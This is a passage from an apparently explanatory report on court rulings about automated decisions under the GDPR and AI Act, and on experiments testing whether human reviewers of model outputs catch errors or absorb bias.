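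The CJEU didn't define "strongly" or set a threshold. If a bank's officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants whose score is too low, that surely qualifies. If they refuse 60, the case is less clear, because the score still matters a great deal but 40 people got a loan because an officer disagreed with it. Only the bank knows its refusal rate. OQ benefited from a factual finding about banks in general, but a rejected job applicant might struggle to get a similar finding about one employer.

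It is also uncertain how far the ruling covers a bank that runs its own model, as the nurse's bank does. The argument about a gap depends on three parties being involved, and a bank that holds both the score and the loan file can't claim to lack the information. But the CJEU's reading of "decision" doesn't depend on who calculates the score, and it would be strange if a bank could avoid Article 22 by calculating the score itself. The broader reading seems better, though a bank could reasonably argue otherwise until the CJEU decides.

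The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. Article 22 prohibits such scoring unless an exception applies, and the German court still had to check whether a national provision on credit scores validly authorised it. That court had already expressed serious doubts that the provision did.

### Reviewers who add nothing

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case in which Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company. Uber insisted that its own staff had made the decisions, saying that specialists in Kraków had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

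The appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had or that they had really assessed the drivers' cases. This matters for other cases because Uber had to prove that its employees had done more than approve what the computer had flagged without thinking, and the drivers did not have to prove otherwise. If a Dutch court treated the nurse's bank the same way, the officer's signature would prove very little, and the bank would need evidence of what the officer read and considered.

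The court ruled on requests for information in two related cases on the same day. Drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company, had asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how journeys were allocated, according to WageIndicator. In the second Uber case, the requests concerned prices, average ratings and how drivers were matched with passengers. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a notice for a talk by the drivers' lawyer, summarises the outcome as a right to personal data and to meaningful information about the logic of systems used for matching, fraud detection and pricing.

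Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not handing over everything the April decision required, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Few people who are refused a loan could keep up a case for that long, but these drivers had the support of Worker Info Exchange, which helps platform workers obtain their data.

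### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

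According to *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French data protection authority CNIL, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber's systems automatically blocked drivers for two reasons. They temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken a detour to raise the fare. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. The AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and considered their effect significant because a blocked driver can't earn money through the app. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

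Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, quotes an Uber spokesperson who strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. Uber says it has never automated permanent deactivations, that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human review and a chance for drivers to object. It also says few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out the fraud suspensions, so it is not a count of everyone the case concerns.

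Uber has stopped the practices that the AP objected to and has appealed. No court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* in October 2026. Sterling notes that appeals often reduce or reverse large fines of this kind.

The fine shows that breaching Article 22 can be expensive, but it may be less useful than the 2023 ruling as a guide to human review. According to the AP, nobody reviewed the deactivations, so it did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. If Uber persuaded the court that employees had confirmed the permanent deactivations, the judges would have to determine what those employees knew and did, and they would need records from as early as 2018.

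### What a refused customer may learn

In the leading case on disclosure, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she couldn't afford it. The data protection authority ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose more than it already had.

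*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a CJEU judgment, recounts that an operator refused CK a phone contract because of an assessment that found her credit standing poor. D&B told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. This answer did not explain why she had been refused.

An Austrian federal court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what D&B would have to provide:

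- the personal data used as factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

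The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result (paragraph 58). They must be able to understand which of their data a company used (61). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough by itself, because most people couldn't use either (59). Complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining. The explanation must help the person respond to the decision and contest it (55 and 56), so an accurate description that doesn't help them do so fails to satisfy the GDPR.

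The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for D&B to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result (62). This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one that would tell applicant A about the score of 604. Under the CJEU's wording, the national court is free to ask for something else. The CJEU did not discuss who chooses the counterfactual, so a lender could pick one that doesn't mention A's false entry.

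A could fill that gap with another part of the judgment. The CJEU treated checking the data as a separate matter, covered by the general right of access to one's personal data (63). It added that if D&B had never given CK the credit profile the operator actually relied on, she could obtain it through the same right (64). D&B would then have to explain why the two results differed (65). The affected person can therefore obtain the input, the real output and an account of how one led to the other.

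The right to that explanation still applies only if the decision was solely automated, so the nurse may lose it if her bank proves that its officer reviewed the file properly. After *SCHUFA*, she could instead ask the credit agency for an explanation if the bank drew strongly on a score the agency had calculated.

### Trade secrets

EU law counts information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a scoring formula could well meet that definition, but one applicant's input and score could hardly do so. The directive on trade secrets states in a recital that it should not affect people's rights to see and correct their data.

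Austrian law normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be balanced case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance (75). If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see (76).

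This is a reasonable compromise because the authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so D&B can show them its formula without publishing it, and a judge can compare the formula with the explanation CK received. The CJEU also repeated that companies should, where possible, disclose personal data in a way that doesn't infringe other people's rights (72), which supports showing the nurse the phone bills without the other customer's name.

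The disadvantage is delay. The CJEU didn't say that the company must go to the authority as soon as it receives a request. If the company sends an explanation with little detail and waits, the customer has to complain. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still in court more than five years later over what it entitled her to.

The Amsterdam court's earlier ruling in the Uber litigation was more categorical. Eurofound summarises it as holding that companies can't use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions. A Dutch court would now have to follow the CJEU's method and weigh the interests in each case, though it could often reach the same answer.

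### Passenger data and the link between review and disclosure

The cases so far treat human review and disclosure separately, but the CJEU had to consider them together in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation brought the case to challenge the Belgian law implementing an EU directive on airline passenger records. Under the directive, airlines send these records, which include itineraries and payment details, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares them with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Officials must then review every match individually by non-automated means. Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether the directive was compatible with fundamental rights.

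The CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), explains that authorities may use these powers only as far as strictly necessary. The system was upheld in large part because officials review the software's matches. In 2018 and 2019, at least five of every six people the software flagged turned out on review to be false matches (paragraph 106).

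In paragraph 194, on self-learning systems, the CJEU held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if the system can change them, or their weights, "without human intervention or review". *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, quotes the court's reason from paragraph 195, that the opacity of AI may make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. The CJEU concluded that such technology could undermine the officials' individual review and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court.

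Overseeing a decision and challenging it both depend on knowing the reasons for it. If an official doesn't know why the software flagged a passenger, the official can't check the reason and the passenger can't dispute it. The loan officer and the nurse have much the same problem when the screen shows 18% and neither can see the phone bills.

The CJEU then set out what proper review requires:

- Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules (205), and the unit must have objective criteria for checking both whether a match is right and whether the processing discriminates (206).
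- The unit must document its processing, including the human review, so that others can verify that it was lawful (207).
- Authorities must take the result of the human review into account and, where relevant, prefer it to the software's (208).
- The person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authority needn't reveal the criteria themselves at that stage (210).
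- In court, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. So must the person, except where state security is at risk (211).

These requirements go well beyond Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't require a review of every case or written reasons for agreeing with a model. They also allow disclosure in stages. A passenger learns enough to decide whether to sue and sees the details only after suing, which protects the criteria from people who might try to evade them. Staged disclosure might suit fraud detection in a benefits office, but it suits a refused loan less well, because the nurse needs to see two entries and shouldn't have to sue to find them.

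The scope of paragraph 194 is open to argument. It interprets one phrase in one directive and doesn't ban machine learning in other areas. Even for passenger data, it describes systems that change their criteria without human intervention or review. A bank's model typically keeps the same weights until somebody refits it, so the wording would not obviously cover a similar system at an airport. Paragraph 195's concern about opacity applies equally to a fixed model that nobody can interpret. A court that relied on that concern would ask whether the official and the passenger can understand the match, and would care less about when the model last changed.

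### Fair-hearing cases in the Netherlands and the United States

National courts had addressed the same problem years earlier without relying on Article 22. In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on a challenge by environmental groups to permits for farms and other projects that release nitrogen near protected nature areas. Authorities had used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen each project would deposit. The court warned that a decision which depends on such a program can become a black box, so that the other side cannot check it and is at a disadvantage in court. It therefore required the government to publish all the choices, data and assumptions behind the program in good time, without waiting for a request.

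AERIUS contains no machine learning, and officials issued the permits, so the ruling shows that the difficulty is older than AI and remains even when a person signs the decision. Publishing assumptions, however, helps most when the parties disagree about them. It would have helped the nurse less, since the error was in her own record. The Dutch Supreme Court came closer to the nurse's situation in 2018, when it applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations that homeowners wanted to contest for tax purposes.

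Teachers in Houston, Texas, sued their school district over how it rated them. Software from the company SAS estimated each teacher's contribution from students' test results, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the method secret, and the teachers' expert, who had limited access to it during the lawsuit, could not reproduce the scores. The district had also told teachers that it couldn't promptly correct a mistake in one score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

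In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to ensure that the scores threatening their jobs were correct. He did not order SAS, the company that produced the scores, to reveal its secrets. If a public body can't use a secret method fairly, he wrote, it should stop using it for such decisions, and the company can keep its secret. This seems fairer than the usual argument over disclosure, because it puts the burden of secrecy on the body that chose to buy a secret system. The case settled that autumn, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

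In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, including trying to flee from the police. His presentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company would not disclose how it weighted the factors.

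Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It pointed out that he had seen his scores in the report and could check the inputs, which came from his own answers and public records. Like applicant A without the recalculated score, Loomis could have found a false entry in his record but couldn't have shown how much it affected his scores.

Loomis also had trouble showing that the scores had affected his sentence, because the trial judge said it would have been the same without them. But the Supreme Court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the determining factor. It also required each report to warn that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that studies have raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders. The warnings are a weak safeguard, since a judge who reads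 that a score may be unreliable still doesn't know whether it is unreliable for a particular defendant. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

The two American rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. Both courts asked whether the person could check the result. The Houston judge thought the teachers couldn't, while the Wisconsin court considered access to the inputs and the scores sufficient. The scores were also the district's main reason for acting against the teachers, whereas Loomis's judge had other reasons for the sentence.

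### Who has to follow these rulings

| Ruling | Who has to follow it | What others can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Courts and authorities throughout the EU, when they apply the same GDPR articles | Arguments about other laws that deal with automated decisions |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Courts and authorities throughout the EU, for passenger data | Its reasoning on opacity and effective remedies, especially in cases against public authorities |
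| Amsterdam appeal rulings on Uber and Ola | The companies and the drivers in those cases | A careful test of symbolic review, which other courts may adopt |
| AP fine on Uber | Uber, unless a court overturns it | The AP's view of what Article 22 prohibits |
| AERIUS | The parties, and in practice Dutch administrative authorities | The duty to publish assumptions before anyone asks |
| *Houston Federation of Teachers* | The parties, until they settled | The idea that an authority should give up a method it can't open to challenge |
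| *State v. Loomis* | Courts in Wisconsin | A view of how little disclosure might be enough |

The first row matters most for the nurse because her bank is a private company, and the fair-hearing cases in the lower rows concern public authorities. A family refused a benefit could use more of the cases in the table. But the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the CJEU relied on when it ruled on passenger data, binds national authorities only when they apply EU law. To rely on that right, the family would need to show a link between the benefit decision and an EU rule.

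### Questions still before the CJEU

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria referred the first questions on the AI Act to the Court of Justice of the EU. In the earliest case, C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the automatic calculation of the fees fell under Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making*, 2025).

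The court referred 17 questions to the CJEU, listed in *Case C-806/24, Yettel Bulgaria* (2025). It asked whether a customer can learn which algorithm calculated an invoice and what went into it, whether a judge can demand the source code, and whether a judge hearing the dispute can act as the human reviewer. Question 14 was whether the customer should have to pay part of the legal costs if the company explains its calculation only after suing, a practical point that scholars of explanation tend to overlook. A customer who might have paid or settled after an earlier explanation has a good argument against paying those costs.

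Article 86 is an unlikely basis for the claims in C-806/24. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, and calculating phone bills isn't one of the uses listed in Annex III. The article also didn't apply yet when the court referred its questions. Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* in May that neither this reference nor C-245/25 could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet". There seems to have been no ruling on the substance of C-806/24 by early December.

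The same court sent a second request in the same dispute in July 2025 (C-502/25). The CJEU dismissed it that December as manifestly inadmissible, without interpreting Article 86. According to the notice in *Yettel Bulgaria II* (2026), the Sofia court had not sufficiently explained why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to the national law in the case.

C-245/25 is a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers. A court-appointed expert used software that may contain AI to produce a report, adapted the software to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* sets out the ten questions referred to the Court of Justice. Some concern whether the expert's checks satisfy the right to an explanation or whether he must account for every calculation. Two others concern whether courts can invoke the AI Act before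 the relevant provisions apply. The case was still pending in August 2026.

Like the loan officer, the expert in that case signs a conclusion that comes partly from a machine. EU Law Radar suggests applying the *SCHUFA* test by asking whether the court itself "draws strongly" on an output that neither the judge nor the expert generated. That would be a sensible way to think about the evidence, but the CJEU would have to read Article 86 very broadly to adopt it. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation and contains no general rule about how experts must check their tools.

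The reference most likely to affect ordinary consumers is C-568/25, which concerns the GDPR. An Austrian consumer association is suing Universal Versand, a mail-order company that uses automatic credit checks to decide whether customers may pay by invoice or in instalments. The Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) describes the system in its request, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025, Dutch translation). For new customers, the company automatically queries a credit agency. If the agency doesn't know the person, or the result is red, the customer must pay by credit card or PayPal. A green result means approval. Only a yellow result goes to an employee, who consults the database and decides.

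The company's own customer rating uses data such as age, address, product type and ordering method. Its privacy notice also states that people with a paid email service are statistically less likely to default than people with a free one. Customers would probably not think to contest this because they would be unlikely to guess it.

The Austrian judges ask first whether refusing a payment method significantly affects someone who can still buy the goods another way. They are inclined to think it doesn't, but are unsure after *SCHUFA*. A person without a credit card or the money to pay at once may see little difference between being refused that payment method and being refused credit.

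If Article 22 applies, the judges want to know what makes an automated decision "necessary" for a contract. The lower courts thought human checks would be impossible in practice, because the company receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month and about 90% use invoice or instalments. At three minutes each, roughly 50,000 checks would take 2,500 hours a month, or about 16 full-time employees, for orders worth €650 on average. Reviewing only the refusals would require fewer people. The lower courts' other argument, that online shoppers expect an immediate answer, seems stronger. The European Commission's proposal to treat such decisions as necessary even where a person could make them would settle this point in the company's favour.

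The judges also ask who must prove which categories of data the company collected and whether those data can predict default. A customer who bears that burden would have to prove what went into a rating that only the company can see. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reported the reference that November, and the CJEU does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

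## Experiments on people who review model outputs

Courts have asked whether a person really reviewed a decision. Experiments can test whether the review helped, because the researchers know which of the model's outputs are wrong and can count how many of those the participants catch. The nurse's bank can't do this with its ordinary files because nobody there knows which refusals are mistakes.

### Reviewers can add more errors than they remove

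Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of those 100 but wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 errors. That leaves 115 errors (70 + 45), 15 more than without the reviewer.

More generally, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer reverses, and *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer reverses. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *r* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently if *c*/*r* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. The reviewer above is only six times as likely to do so (30% against 5%), so review doesn't reduce the number of errors.

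| Model's error rate | How many times likelier the reviewer must be to reverse a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|
| 25% | More than 3 |
| 10% | More than 9 |
| 2% | More than 49 |

A better model is harder for a reviewer to improve on. But this calculation counts all errors equally, and a benefits office may reasonably think that wrongly cutting off a family is worse than wrongly paying one. A reviewer who slightly increases the total number of errors could still be worth having if they correct the most harmful ones.

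*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people online judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, participants corrected 97 wrong outputs and reversed 208 right ones. This left 361 errors, whereas always following the advice would have left 250. Participants were about 1.4 times as likely to reverse wrong advice as right advice. This ratio needed to be above three for their changes to reduce the number of errors.

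Mishra and colleagues also varied what participants saw. Some saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications, a written explanation, or both. People who saw everything made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict, mostly because they followed the advice more often. They accepted 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% in the verdict-only group, and reversed 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%, although the differences across the four groups in how often people reversed wrong advice could be due to chance. As Mishra and colleagues point out, anything that makes people follow a mostly correct system more often will raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

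Participants were especially persuaded when the photograph and specification assessments agreed. In those cases, displaying the assessments cut the share of wrong advice that people reversed from 37.5% to 25.0%. But agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had made it equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. A loan officer could similarly treat two red warnings as stronger evidence than one, even though both came from the same faulty credit record.

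The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how well these people would have judged the cars on their own. No one's job or loan was at stake either.

Still, the results matter for how a bank tests its own oversight. In the earlier example, the bank planted 50 files containing another customer's debts and counted how many its officers caught. An officer who objected to every file would catch all 50. So the bank also has to count how many correct outputs its officers reverse, or it can't tell whether a new screen has made them better at spotting errors or just more likely to object.

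### Biased advice in hiring and lending

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) studied how people screen job applicants when AI recommendations favour one race. The 528 participants, all in the United States, had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had judged these four to have similarly good work histories. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and varied how strongly they favoured one group.

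Without recommendations, participants chose a white majority for high-status jobs 49% of the time. When the model moderately favoured white candidates, this rose to 75%, almost exactly the model's rate. It rose to 90% when the model recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices considerably when the model strongly favoured non-white candidates.

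These participants were not obviously careless. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so following the model didn't lower the quality of the shortlist. Each participant also saw only one heavily biased set of recommendations, and a single shortlist of two white candidates isn't enough to reveal a pattern. A recruiter who sees hundreds of lists might notice the bias, but the experiment can't show whether they would. The participants were members of the public rather than professional recruiters, and they received the same pay whatever they chose.

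In a study by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

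One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Despite the warning, participants followed the two models equally often and rated them as equally fair.

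Participants didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model strongly favored one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Bankers who lent 100 points got back about 109 on average without AI and 110 with the generic model, but would have got back 120 if they had always followed the generic model. The researchers had trained the models on data from the same pool of applicants, which may exaggerate the benefit of following them.

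The advice nonetheless affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants tended to favour women, and the fair model removed this preference. The generic model made them less likely to choose Italians, but its effect on gender bias is less clear. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, says that the model led to discrimination against women. The detailed results in the longer report mainly show a weaker bias against men, with a bias against women appearing among male participants.

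The American participants copied the model almost exactly, while the European professionals often ignored it. Professional experience might explain this, but so might other differences. The Europeans earned more for choosing well, the applicants they compared differed in education and income, and they could see the model's grade for each characteristic. Nobody has run both tasks with both groups, so we can't conclude that professionals are generally more independent.

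Gaudeul and colleagues describe their finding as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model's advice even when it would help. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's warning about overcorrecting for automation bias. Overcorrection could lead a bank's officers to reject more good advice while still adopting the model's preferences.

The JRC held follow-up interviews with 13 of its participants. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a model. They also worried that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Loan officers similarly don't find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

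### What earlier experiments found

In 2019, the American researchers Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still made worse predictions than the score alone, and they couldn't reliably tell how accurate either they or the score had been. Seeing the score also raised their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for others. The participants were not judges, so the results are weak evidence of how a court would use the score.

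In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how closely people followed the same prediction when it came from an algorithm and when it came from a human expert. They found no extra deference to the algorithm. This doesn't contradict the CV study, because people can follow wrong advice from a machine even if they would follow it just as readily from a colleague. Article 14 is concerned with over-reliance on the output, whether or not people trust a machine more than a person.

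Their experiments also tested selective adherence, or following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this in one of the experiments, but the 1,345 civil servants in the last one did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it on civil servants who had never heard of the scandal. Researchers often cite this work as evidence of selective adherence, even though the civil servants did not show it.

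In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. The experiments cover many kinds of task, so the average can't predict how a particular bank's officers will perform. They also date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have improved since then, which makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything when both have the same information.

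Medical experiments show how much wrong advice can reduce a skilled reviewer's accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. A real product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long, so the radiologists may have trusted the suggestions more than they would in practice.

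Automation bias explains only some of the errors people make with AI. Bauer cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians used AI to diagnose knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

Whether AI assistance appears to help or harm in these studies depends partly on the comparison. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read radiographic images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. If those effects held, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right in more than about 26% of cases. For students, who gained 13.0 points when the AI was right and lost 9.6 when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%.

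A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system can compare how its doctors perform with and without the AI. The AI Act's oversight duty calls for a different comparison, between the AI alone and the AI with a reviewer. Doctors could do better with the AI than without it but still do worse than the AI alone, in which case they would pass the hospital's test and fail the Act's.

Green and Chen showed that people given a score did worse than the score alone. Mishra and colleagues later counted separately the wrong outputs people corrected and the right ones they made wrong. Later experiments by the JRC and the University of Washington team also used outputs biased towards particular groups instead of outputs with random errors. Random errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes, but reviewers can miss discrimination even when each choice looks reasonable.

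In many of these experiments, the participants saw the same information as the model, and in the JRC's study this was deliberate. The loan officer, by contrast, had a promotion letter that the model couldn't read. A person's advantage may lie mainly in such extra information, so the experiments could underestimate how well a reviewer would do with a full file and enough time, provided the reviewer reads the extra material.

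### Which remedies help

#### Training

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary training. Controlled tests of how much training helps are hard to find. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which all the doctors had received AI training. Those given some wrong advice by a large language model made worse diagnoses than those given error-free advice. The trial shows that trained people remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether the training helped.

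Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention closer to diversity training. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between race and status, before they read the CVs. This changed their selection of some groups by about 13%, generally towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The test seems to have affected which candidates people liked, but the results don't show that it made them less likely to copy the AI.

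#### Warnings

A warning is the most literal way to satisfy Article 14(4)(b), on awareness of automation bias. The JRC's explicit warning about discrimination did not make people rely less on the generic model than on the fair one. This result is discouraging, but it isn't a clean test of the warning because the advice also differed.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a more direct test with 400 online participants. They answered logic questions and estimated quantities, then saw advice from a language model that was good half the time, and answered again. On the logic questions, only the intervention that added a short reminder to verify the advice significantly improved how well people chose between the model's answer and their own. It reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The reminder brought no such improvement on the estimation questions, and overall accuracy did not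 differ significantly between the groups on either task.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That is a fair summary overall, but it leaves out the success on the logic questions. Each participant answered only two questions of each kind, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder would still work after weeks of use, and a loan officer who sees the same sentence forty times a day will probably stop reading it.

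#### Making people judge first

Another way to address over-reliance under Article 14(4)(b) is to withhold the output until the reviewer has formed a view. Buçinca, Malaya and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they accept a suggestion, for example by making them decide before they see it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than simple explanations did. They worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard, and participants liked the most effective designs least.

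Later results conflict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, lists cognitive forcing among the few methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, most clearly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Employers can't select only staff who enjoy it, so this may limit how much the method helps in an ordinary office.

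People who answer before seeing a model's advice can also still use that advice poorly. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all participants had to answer first. On the logic questions, they were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so it can't show how much answering first helped.

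The method has another benefit for the nurse's bank, which these experiments did not measure. If the officer recorded "approve" before seeing the 18%, the file would show that the score had changed the officer's mind, and an appeal reviewer could ask why.

#### Requiring reasons

Although the AI Act doesn't require written reasons, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that employers ask how their systems log overrides under Article 14(4)(d). In the best-known experiment on accountability, Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) had people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Having to justify every override is different from being accountable for accuracy, and it can deter people from overriding at all.

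Suppose the bank asks for reasons only when an officer overrides the model, and the reviewer in the 1,000-case example then makes half as many reversals of each kind. The reviewer corrects 15 wrong outputs and changes about 22 right ones to wrong, leaving roughly 107 errors instead of 115. The total falls because the reviewer overrides the model less often, and it would fall to 100 if the reviewer stopped altogether. Asking for a short reason whether the officer agrees or disagrees would at least avoid making agreement the easier option.

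#### Explanations and the form of the output

Article 14(4)(c) requires that reviewers be able to interpret the output correctly, and providers often respond by adding explanations. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% because people accepted more correct advice. The share of wrong advice they reversed barely changed, going from 40.0% to 37.7%. Participants in the JRC experiment could see on the screen that the generic model had given someone a poor grade for being female or Italian, but they gave its recommendations as much weight as the fair model's.

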